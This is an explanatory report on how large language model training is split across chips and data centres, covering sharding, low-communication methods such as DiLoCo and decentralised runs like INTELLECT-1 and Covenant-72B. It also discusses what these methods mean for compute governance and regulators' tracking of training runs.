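# Model sharding across devices and the governance of AI compute

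## How a large model is split across chips, and what regulators try to track

Model sharding divides one artificial intelligence (AI) model among many processors, so that each stores or computes only part of it. Developers shard large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because no single processor has enough memory to hold one during training or enough speed to finish the work in a useful time. Compute governance is the use of computing power, or "compute", to oversee AI. Its instruments include export controls on processors, reporting duties for large training runs and proposed registers of hardware. Sharding makes this oversight harder because an official who inspects one processor, building or company may see only a fragment of a model, or of the work that produced it.

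A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of learned numbers called weights, or parameters. Anyone who has all the weights and knows the architecture, which is how the operations are arranged, can run the model. The operations run on AI accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, which this report calls chips. A shard is the part of the model, or of its training data, that one chip or group of chips handles.

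Training sets a model's weights through many repeated steps. In each step, the model receives a new batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each token from those before it. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large-scale training from the AI company Hugging Face, divides a step into three operations. In the forward pass, the text goes through the model's layers in order, and each layer produces intermediate results called activations. The backward pass then calculates each weight's gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would alter the error in the predictions. Finally, an optimiser uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

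### Why one chip is not enough

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Microsoft, counts 16 bytes per weight for training with the widely used Adam optimiser in a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Those bytes are split three ways: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running statistics of its gradient. Engineers still use this count, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) adopts it as its convention.

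Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, makes a convenient worked case, because Meta's Llama Team published the training layout of its largest version in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That version has 405 billion weights:

405 billion weights × 16 bytes = 6,480 GB, or about 6.5 TB.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so this completely fills 81 chips. Some software also keeps the gradients in 32-bit form, which raises the total to 8,100 GB, based on the table in *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*. Activations need additional memory, which grows with the batch size and the length of the text. Engineers can save memory by discarding some activations and recomputing them in the backward pass, but this requires extra arithmetic. The finished weights take up only 810 GB at two bytes each, which would fit on eleven H100s.

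The other reason to split a model is speed. Meta reports that the run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that each chip sustained about 400 trillion FLOP per second when 16,384 were running together. At that rate, the run would take about 3,000 years on a single chip and takes about 67 days on all 16,384.

### Ways of dividing the work

Engineers can split a model's training across chips by dividing the training data, the stack of layers, the tables of weights inside a layer, or, in models that have them, the "experts". Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) argue in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that there is no other basic way to split the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. Either several chips share one multiplication, or different chips perform different multiplications, in sequence or at the same time. Fully sharded data parallelism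 is a variant of dividing the data that stores the model differently.

| Method | What one chip holds | What it sends | How often | Link it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A complete copy of the model | Gradients for all the weights | Once per training step | Moderate; tolerates delay |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | An equal share of weights, gradients and optimiser data | Its share of each layer's weights, then gradients | At every layer, in both passes | Fast, though chips can fetch one layer while computing another |
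| Tensor parallelism | A slice of the weight tables in every layer | Partial results | Several times per layer | The fastest; normally inside one server |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of layers | Activations at the edge of the block | Once per portion of text, in each direction | Moderate; works between servers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Activations of tokens that need an expert elsewhere | At each layer with experts, in both passes | Fast; load depends on where tokens go |

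In data parallelism, each complete copy of the model, or replica, processes its own part of the batch and computes its own gradients. The replicas then average their gradients through an "all-reduce", an exchange that gives every replica the same result. They all apply the same update, so they stay identical. With R replicas, each must receive 2(R − 1)/R times the volume of its gradients, which approaches twice that volume as R grows. For 405 billion gradients at two bytes each, this is about 1.6 TB per replica at every step when there are many replicas.

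Adding replicas means either a larger batch or less work for each replica. Past a "critical batch size", the gradients are already accurate enough that more text per step adds little. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a set of slides from Argonne National Laboratory, warns that training also becomes unstable past that size and advises splitting the model instead of adding replicas.

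A more basic limit of plain data parallelism is that the whole model must fit on each chip. Rajbhandari and colleagues noticed that the replicas store the same numbers, and proposed that each chip keep only its share. Engineers call this scheme fully sharded data parallelism. When the computation reaches a layer, the chips send one another the missing weights, use them and discard them, so every weight passes through every chip during a single step even though no chip stores the whole model. This increases traffic between chips by half, but by the researchers' calculation, a model with a trillion weights would fit on 1,024 chips, at about 16 GB each.

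In tensor parallelism, each chip keeps its share of the weights and the chips exchange partial results. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a table of weights W. Two chips can each take half of the columns of W and produce half of the answer, since X[W₁ W₂] = [XW₁ XW₂]. They can also each take half of the rows and produce partial sums, which they must then add together in an operation called an all-reduce. In the transformer, the architecture of most current language models, engineers can alternate the two methods so that each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass. Llama 3 has 126 layers, so the chips make about 250 exchanges each time a portion of text goes through the model, and the computation has to wait for them.

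Tensor parallelism becomes much less efficient when it extends beyond one server. In the experiments behind *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, output per chip fell markedly when tensor parallelism went from 8 chips to 16, and more steeply from 16 to 32. Eight chips in one server share a very fast Nvidia connection, NVLink, but traffic between servers uses a slower network. On 2019 hardware, Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-weight model across two servers and got less than 5% of the chips' peak speed.

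Pipeline parallelism sends much less data between chips. A chip that holds one block of layers passes a list of numbers for each token (16,384 numbers in Llama 3) to the chip with the next block. The drawback is idle time, because later blocks wait for earlier ones. To reduce it, engineers split the batch into micro-batches and send these through one after another. With p blocks and m micro-batches, the idle share in a simple schedule is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). With 16 blocks, the chips are idle 94% of the time if the batch is undivided and 19% if it is split into 64 micro-batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also describe a newer schedule that removes the idle time but uses roughly twice the memory of another improved schedule.

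Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. A layer in these models contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that assigns each token to one or a few of them. Tokens may have to move to an expert on another chip at almost every layer, so traffic grows with the number of layers. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, a 126-layer model with its experts spread over sixteen chips would send nearly eight times as much data between chips as the same model cut into sixteen pipeline blocks. If a token goes to several experts, the chips must also combine the experts' outputs, in an exchange like the one in tensor parallelism.

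Large runs combine these methods because relying on one across a whole cluster takes more bandwidth than using several moderately. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's main layout was 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. Eight chips split the tables inside each layer. Sixteen such groups each held about eight layers, so one replica of the model took 128 chips. The run trained 128 replicas in parallel, with a form of full sharding that spread the gradients and optimiser data across them. Not counting that sharding, each chip worked with about 3.2 billion of the 405 billion weights, or less than 1%.

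The types of parallelism are nested according to the bandwidth and delay of the links between chips. Meta put tensor parallelism innermost, inside a server, because it needs the most bandwidth and the least delay, and data parallelism outermost because it tolerates delay best. The easiest way to spread a training run over long distances is therefore to separate the replicas. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo take this approach and synchronise the replicas only rarely.

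A given shard also does not stay with a given chip. Meta used 8,192 chips in one configuration and 16,384 in two others, one of which also divided long texts among chips. Chips also fail, and Foreman lists 419 failures in 54 days of the Llama 3 run. In his own work, he reserves 522 servers to train on 512 and swaps in spares. He also describes saved copies of a model from which a run can resume with the model divided differently. An inspector who established what a chip held one day therefore could not assume that it held the same thing a few days later.

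### Counting the compute of a run

The size of a training run usually means its total FLOP, as distinct from the FLOP per second that describe a chip's speed. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) sets out. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations, and the backward pass costs about twice as much, which makes four more. Llama 3 had 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

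6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This agrees with the figure that Meta gives.

The formula 6ND only approximates training compute. It leaves out the part of the work that grows with the length of the text. Researchers have also differed over what to include in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares two well-known studies, only one of which counted the weights that encode vocabulary and word position. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should cover only the weights that a token uses. When chips recompute discarded activations, they perform operations that 6ND omits, so a count taken from the hardware can exceed one calculated from the model.

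Dividing the training work among chips does not change the estimate of total compute. If R replicas each process an equal share of the data, together they perform R × 6N(D/R) = 6ND operations. If K chips each hold an equal share of the weights and handle all the data, the total is K × 6(N/K)D = 6ND. When both methods are used, each of the K × R chips performs 6(N/K)(D/R) operations, so the total is still 6ND. For Llama 3, each chip performs about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Idle time and slow links lengthen the run, but they do not add to this total.

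The developer knows N and D and can quickly estimate the total compute. An outsider has to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran, and a guess at how busy they were (Meta's reached 38 to 43% of their peak). A cloud company that had rented out 4,096 of the 16,384 chips could arrive at about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the total. It could not tell from that figure whether the customer had trained one smaller model or part of a larger one. To calculate the true total, someone would need the figures for all the parts and would have to know that they belonged to the same training run. The total matters because some laws attach duties to it.

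### What governments try to track

Governments and their advisers have tried to track chips, training runs and weights. Rules on chips concern who buys the hardware and where it is. Tracking a training run means knowing who is training a model and with how much compute. Weights matter because they are the product of training, and a thief who copies them does not need to repeat it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute became the favoured input to track. Large-scale training is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold a physical object from a buyer, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips are also quantifiable because they can be counted and their specifications are published. Finally,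 few firms make them. At the time of the paper, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that these market conditions could change.

Regulators can count the chips someone has or the compute used to train a particular model. The chip count shows how much computing someone could do, while the training total measures how much went into that model. A rule can use the training total to decide which models deserve attention, without regulating the chips. Sharding a model doesn't change the number of chips, but it means the training total has to be added up across all the shards.

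Weights are the hardest of the three to track. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models as hard to detect and quantify, and a single copy needs relatively little compute to run, so finding the machines it runs on is extremely difficult. This is their main argument for monitoring development as well as use, since the hardware used in development is conspicuous. They concede that compute is an imperfect guide to danger, because a small specialised model may be harmful and better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. They also acknowledge that close monitoring puts privacy and commercial secrets at risk.

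### Where the difficulty begins: site, owner and jurisdiction

Sharding alone hides little from regulators. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that every frontier training run is spread over many chips. If those chips are in one data centre, a single operator has the records for all of them, inspectors have one site to visit, and one government has authority over it. Oversight becomes harder when a run's shards cross any of three boundaries.

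Power demand is a strong reason to spread a training run beyond one site. Kryś and colleagues put the demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, equivalent to about 80,000 households. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 500 systems and found that power needs had doubled every year. If the trend held, the leading machine of 2030 would have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts. Few places can supply that much power, but several smaller sites could share the load. Ordinary training methods work poorly across distant sites, however, because they exchange so much data at every step. At the speeds Meta reported, Llama 3 took roughly six seconds per step, whereas moving 1.6 TB of gradients through a 1-gigabit internet connection would take more than three and a half hours. Training across sites therefore requires special fibre links or less frequent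 synchronisation. It also means that an inspector cannot measure the whole run from a single building, power bill or set of machines.

A training run's total compute is also harder to track when the chips have different owners. A company using five of its own data centres can add up the total itself. When the chips belong to several cloud providers or to volunteers, each owner can report only its own share, and the run's coordinator, if there is one, may be the only party that knows the total.

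The last boundary is between legal jurisdictions. An authority can demand records from a firm on its own territory, but it may have no power over a firm abroad that holds the remaining shards. A single company's run can also cross this boundary if the company trains the model in two countries.

Kryś and colleagues propose two terms for cases that policy debates often confuse. "Distributed" once meant only that training used several chips, but every large run now does, so they reserve "distributed training" for a run across physically distant pools of compute under one central coordinator. "Decentralised training" uses compute that a community contributes, without a central coordinator. Their grid classifies training runs by number of parties and number of locations. xAI's Grok 3 is their example of one party at one location, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of one party at many locations, and INTELLECT-1,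 a model trained over the internet on contributed chips, of many parties at many locations. The square for many parties at one location contains only a question mark.

The grid has no axis for jurisdiction, which has to be checked separately in each case because both distributed and decentralised runs may stay within one country. "Decentralised" is also a matter of degree. Kryś and colleagues found no training protocol that had completely removed central control, so in practice the term has to cover projects with a weak coordinator as well as those with none.

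Distributed and decentralised training rely on much the same techniques but leave a regulator in different positions. The company behind a distributed run knows N and D, and a regulator can ask for them, whereas a decentralised run may have no equivalent party to ask. Kryś and colleagues stress that chips still matter in both cases. The new methods reduce how much chips must communicate, and therefore the need to put them side by side, but chips still have to do the arithmetic.

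## Training one model in several data centres: Gemini, GPT-4.5 and Google's DiLoCo

Google has used more than one data centre to train its Gemini models since the first generation in 2023. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on that generation, describes how the largest version, Gemini Ultra, was trained. Google groups its own AI chips, called TPUs, into units called SuperPods, and it trained Gemini Ultra on SuperPods in several data centres. It used model parallelism inside each SuperPod and data parallelism between them, much as Meta did with its servers for Llama 3. Training was synchronous, so the replicas exchanged gradients at every step and none could start the next step early. Google writes that its network had enough bandwidth and short enough delays to allow this.

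*Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a similar account of a later model. Google again used synchronous data parallelism, this time across several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. When some chips failed, the software reconfigured the run to continue on the rest at about 97% of normal speed. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. Google attributes the remainder to these reconfigurations and to rare cases where they failed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), a retrospective on the company's hardware, reports 97% on a similar measure for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

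OpenAI took the same step with GPT-4.5, its large model of early 2025. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said in a video that the compute OpenAI needed was not available in one cluster. "We had to go to multicluster training," he said, according to the transcript in *GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's personal website. Kryś and colleagues, citing OpenAI's launch presentation, count GPT-4.5 among the models trained in several data centres. Tootoonchian's remark alone does not establish this, because two clusters could be on the same campus.

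The distances between sites are mostly unknown. Kryś and colleagues found no public figures for GPT-4.5 or for Gemini 1.5, another multi-site model. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the Gemini 2.5 sites as nearby buildings, so that run may not have covered a long distance. The same article reports that in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, and that Microsoft plans to link large AI data centres in different regions to train models together. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, has put Microsoft's contracts with fibre companies at over $10 billion.

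### Why companies spread a run over several sites

Tootoonchian's reason was a shortage of chips in one place, but for the next generation of sites the scarce input is electricity. Epoch AI quotes John Ketchum, head of NextEra, the largest US utility, as saying that some locations could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Applications to connect loads above 200 megawatts to the grid take more than 55 months. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one very large customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than it expected, and would rather sell smaller amounts in several regions. Land and planning permission also limit a single campus.

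Even so, developers have not given up on large campuses. Epoch AI expects companies to build each site as large as they can and to split a training run only when they have no other option. Every link between sites can fail, software for several sites is harder to write, and each location has its own permits and labour market. A company with one big campus could also adopt a future training method that needs more communication, which scattered sites could not support.

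### The bandwidth problem

The main technical obstacle is the volume of gradients, which ordinary data parallelism transfers at every step. A model with 70 billion weights has 140 GB of gradients at two bytes each, or 1,120 gigabits. A link of 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), the speed of one network port on a recent Nvidia server, carries that in about 3 seconds, while a 1 Gbit/s connection takes about 19 minutes.

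Delay is a smaller problem for data parallelism. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km, which hardly matters when replicas exchange data once per step. Tensor parallelism needs far more exchanges, about 250 for each portion of text in Llama 3. Over 1,000 km, these would add at least 1.25 seconds, whatever the link's bandwidth, so each replica stays within one site.

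Kryś and colleagues illustrate the cost of waiting with a simple case. Each training step takes 4 seconds of computing, and synchronising the replicas over the internet takes 60 seconds. If the chips stop work while they synchronise, the share of time they spend computing is

U = H × t / (H × t + s),

where t is the computing time per step, s the time to synchronise and H the number of steps between synchronisations. With H = 1, U is 4/64, or 6.25%. With H = 500, it is 2,000/2,060, or 97%.

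The same formula gives the following results for the 70-billion-weight model, again with 4 seconds of computing per step. The transfer times assume the gradients are sent once. A real exchange can move up to twice as much data, although software can overlap part of the transfer with other work.

| Link between sites | Time to send 140 GB | Share of time computing, synchronising every step | Share of time computing, synchronising every 500 steps |
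|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 0.4% | 64% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 112 seconds | 3% | 95% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 11 seconds | 26% | 99% |
| 400 Gbit/s | 3 seconds | 59% | over 99% |

A company can therefore buy much faster links or synchronise much less often. Google bought faster links for Gemini 1.0 and 2.5. Synchronising less often is difficult because the weights of replicas that train separately on different data diverge, and a plain average of those weights may make a poor model.

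### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is a method from Google DeepMind for keeping such replicas together. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, a way of training a shared model on data that stays with its owners. It runs two optimisers, an inner one at each site and an outer one for the shared model:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training data.
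2. Each site trains its replica alone for H inner steps, using AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimiser.
3. Site m subtracts its new weights from the old ones, Δₘ = θ − θₘ. The result has one number per weight, so it is as large as a set of gradients.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)/M, where M is the number of sites.
5. The outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ.
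6. Every site replaces its weights with the updated θ and begins the next H steps.

DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running memory of earlier differences and moves the weights further in directions that persist from one round to the next. In the experiments of Douillard and colleagues, this worked better than subtracting Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the sites' weights.

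Each site holds a complete replica of the model, which engineers can still split across local devices by layer, within layers or by expert, using the site's fast links. An intruder or inspector who reached one site could therefore find a usable copy of the whole model.

### What DiLoCo costs in model quality

In the original DiLoCo test, Douillard and colleagues trained a small model of 150 million weights with eight workers that synchronised every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, and ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30. A third run, which did the same amount of computing in one long series of steps, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Synchronising every 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9% compared with every 50 steps. However,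 the researchers had tuned the outer optimiser but not the inner training settings, and their largest model had only 400 million weights.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), also at Google, made a stricter comparison in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They tuned DiLoCo and data parallelism separately for seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, and used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion. DiLoCo's replicas synchronised every 30 steps. The table below gives DiLoCo's loss, a measure of prediction error, relative to ordinary data parallelism. A minus sign means DiLoCo did better.

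| Weights | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.22% | −0.18% | +0.18% | not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | not reported |

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale relative to data parallelism, and their results up to 2.4 billion weights support this. The results for the two larger models are less clear. With four replicas, DiLoCo's disadvantage was larger at 10 billion weights than at 4 billion, although the researchers' fitted curve put DiLoCo slightly ahead at 10 billion. The settings for these models were chosen by prediction and may have been slightly off. Two models are not enough to overturn the trend, but they are a reason for caution in extending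 it to models many times larger.

DiLoCo still beat ordinary training with only one replica, which has no others to synchronise with, so some of its advantage comes from the outer optimiser and is unrelated to distance. At 10 billion weights, moving from one replica to two did not measurably worsen results, and moving from one to four worsened them by about half a percent.

Charles and colleagues also simulated how much bandwidth larger models would need between sites. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time with a model the size of Llama 3, ordinary data parallelism would need about 324 Gbit/s. DiLoCo would need 34 Gbit/s if it synchronised every 100 steps and 13 Gbit/s if it synchronised every 300. These figures assume that each step takes 26 seconds. Meta's steps took about six seconds, and at that pace the links would have to be several times faster.

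### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original method, the sites send nothing for hundreds of steps, then send everything at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to reduce peak traffic and waiting. First, the sites synchronise one fragment of the model, a few layers, at a time on a staggered schedule. With two fragments, each synchronised every 100 steps (H = 100), one is sent at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. In a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, this cuts peak traffic to an eighth. Second, the sites keep training while a fragment is in transit, and blend it with their newer weights when it arrives. Third, they compress each number they send to four bits.

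The main test used a model with one billion weights and 250 billion tokens of text. Ordinary data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes between two replicas, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, about 400 times less. Synchronising once every 100 steps reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and compression reduced it by a further factor of about four. Both runs reached a final loss of 2.45. On three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two and 2.3 points lower on ARC-Easy. The researchers estimate that over a 1 Gbit/s link the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours and the Streaming DiLoCo run under nine.

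Douillard and colleagues also simulated training a model with 100 billion weights. Their method needed at most 5 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while data parallelism needed about 300 Gbit/s. Larger models can manage with slower links, because computing time grows faster than the number of weights, which leaves more time to send each fragment. The simulation measured only speed, not how well such a model would learn.

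An independent test found that the parts depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested only the overlap between training and sending, without the fragments or the compression, on a 1.5-billion-weight model. Training became unstable and failed after about 900 steps with the paper's usual settings, and after about 500 with those of the Streaming DiLoCo paper. The paper concluded that sending the model in fragments is crucial to stability. This does not contradict the original result, which used all three changes, but it suggests that the method is more sensitive to changes in its design than its headline figures imply.

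### Decoupled DiLoCo

In both earlier versions, every site still has to reach the same step before the model can synchronise, so one broken machine can hold up the rest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026) removed this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace. A central program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared copy of the weights.

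At every step, each learner sends the syncer a count of the steps it has taken and the tokens it has processed since its last update. When a fragment is due to be synchronised, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one, and then for a short grace period so that others can join. It combines their versions of the fragment, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and more text per step, and sends the result back. A learner that has failed is left out until it recovers, while the others keep training.

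The researchers used Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners to train a 5-billion-weight model on one trillion tokens. Without failures, the model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data parallelism. They then simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, though the real experiments used only thousands of chips. In the simulation, the cluster was productive 88% of the time with Decoupled DiLoCo and 58% with data parallelism, and the benchmark scores changed little.

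A mixture-of-experts model lost slightly more, with a text average of 67.9 against 68.4. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from 59.1 to 55.5. The researchers think such differences are probably noise, and the same model scored 59.4 in a run with simulated failures, which supports that explanation.

In other experiments, four learners trained throughout and up to twelve more joined for limited periods, as if a company were borrowing chips that were idle at night. With the same total computing, the extra learners cut training time by 38% and left quality about the same. The method also worked with a mixture of faster and slower chips.

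All these results come from models far smaller than frontier models. Training a model with 5 billion weights on one trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3. Across the four Google papers, well-tuned DiLoCo usually comes within about 1% of ordinary training. This evidence doesn't show whether that would hold with dozens of sites and a thousand times more compute.

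### Ordinary training over long distances

Epoch AI calculated that a company could spread an enormous training run over much of the eastern United States without DiLoCo. In its 2025 scenario, one developer builds data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants with spare capacity, from Illinois to Georgia. The data centres draw 10 gigawatts in total, and 4,800 km of fibre connects them. Epoch AI calls this "decentralized" training, but by Kryś and colleagues' definitions it is distributed training, because one company controls every site.

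The imagined model has 72 trillion weights, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the chips could complete in about 100 days. Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, so each step takes about five seconds, and allows a quarter of a second for synchronising. Signals take 24 milliseconds of that to travel the length of the network. To send the gradients in the rest of that time, the links would have to carry 6 million Gbit/s, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

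Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, against about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. Even if the chips did no work while they synchronised, the run would take about five days longer. The weakest assumption is probably the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller models. It is 17 times the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. With batches half as big, steps would be half as long and the links would need about twice the bandwidth.

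Much shorter links are already on sale. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that WhiteFibre began offering two data centres 83 km apart as a single cluster on 6 October 2026. The company claims a capacity of 136,000 Gbit/s over twelve strands of fibre and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. The delay is credible, since light in fibre would need about 0.83 milliseconds for the same trip, but the capacity figure comes only from WhiteFibre. At the claimed capacity, 140 GB of gradients would cross in under a hundredth of a second. Customers can now rent a cluster that spans two data centres, so know-your-customer rules have to cover such rentals.

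### What a site still reveals

Large sites remain easy to detect when a company splits a training run among them. The smallest site in Epoch AI's scenario would draw 300 megawatts, close to the 350 megawatts of xAI's Memphis data centre in 2025. A site that size needs a utility contract or its own power plant, and its halls and cooling equipment appear on satellite images. It would hold about 110,000 chips, and an order that large leaves records with the manufacturer, the server maker and the buyer.

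Ownership is concentrated too. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a 2025 article from the AI news site Transformer, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about multi-site training overstated. The article estimates that around a dozen companies have enough data-centre capacity for frontier models, even if capacity is pooled across several sites. It argues that governments could track these companies' chip purchases and that new fibre routes would be hard to hide. The fibre argument is the weakest, because it assumes that sites need very fast links. If DiLoCo works at the frontier, a few Gbit/s might be enough, and a company could lease that on existing lines.

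When all training took place in one building, the chips there set an upper limit on the size of any run, but an observer can't infer that limit from one site if training is spread across several. In Epoch AI's scenario, the smallest site has 3% of the servers. An analyst who watched it for 100 days and didn't know about the other 22 sites would estimate at most about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, when the true figure was over thirty times higher. Adding up all of a company's sites can give too high an estimate, because some may be training other models or serving users. If chips can join and leave a run, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, even a correct list of sites may be out of date within hours.

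The company still knows the total and can answer questions about all its sites. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer receives a running count of tokens from every learner, so the company could easily record the total and, if a law required it, report it. A regulator can ask a company within its jurisdiction for the total even if some of the sites are abroad, but it may be unable to inspect those sites to check the answer.

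The growing use of reinforcement learning could make both the links and the totals harder to interpret. In this method, a model writes many attempted answers and learns from the ones that score well. Kryś and colleagues estimate that it can involve a thousand forward passes for each backward pass. Sites that only produce attempts receive new weights from time to time and send back text and scores, but they do not exchange gradients. The publication Transformer warns that this could remove the need for the large buildings and fibre works that make multi-site training easy to monitor, although Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told it that the effects were still highly uncertain. From the outside, such a site might look much like one that answers customers' questions, even though its computing contributes to a training run.

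## Training over the internet with volunteered chips: INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

Decentralised training usually relies on ordinary internet connections. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s), plain data parallelism would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights), according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Most projects therefore use DiLoCo or a similar method. They also have to cope with participants who leave without warning and, if anyone may join, participants who cheat.

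### INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1, led by the startup Prime Intellect, was an early success for this approach. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first project to train a 10-billion-weight model across the globe. Training took 42 days in October and November 2024 and covered one trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Thirty contributors supplied servers in North America, Europe and Asia, each with eight H100s. The run began with four servers and never had more than 14 at once.

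Each server held a complete copy of the model and trained it for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, before exchanging changes with the other servers as 8-bit numbers. The exchange typically took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States and 469 seconds when they spanned three continents. The chips spent 96% of the time computing in the US-only arrangement and 83% in the global one.

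A new server took 30 to 60 minutes to copy the current model from one already in the run, while the others waited. Every server sent a signal to a central store every two seconds, and the software dropped any server that sent none for six seconds. When four of the 12 servers dropped out at once, the system could not handle the loss, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

The finished model was weak for its size. It scored 37.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while Meta's first 13-billion-weight Llama had scored 46.9 after training on the same number of tokens. Prime Intellect admitted only contributors it had approved. Some were well-known organisations such as Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis, but many others appear in the report only under their online handles.

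### How Covenant-72B worked

Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI announced in March 2026, had no list of approved contributors. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give its size as 72.7 billion weights and its training data as about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (72.7 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1. The run was organised through Bittensor, a network that rewards AI work with its own cryptocurrency and records participation on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. The chips were volunteered only in a loose sense, because their owners expected payment.

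Each participant, or peer, needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The reason is memory: at 16 bytes per weight, training a replica takes about 1.2 TB, which is most of what eight B200s have. Such a server costs about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, a post about another Bittensor project. Training proceeded in rounds:

1. Every peer trained alone for 30 steps, within a fixed window of 20 minutes, on data assigned to it.
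2. It compressed the differences between its old and new weights and uploaded them to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a US internet company.
3. A program called a validator scored the uploads and selected up to 20 of them.
4. All the peers downloaded the selected files and used the average to update the shared model.

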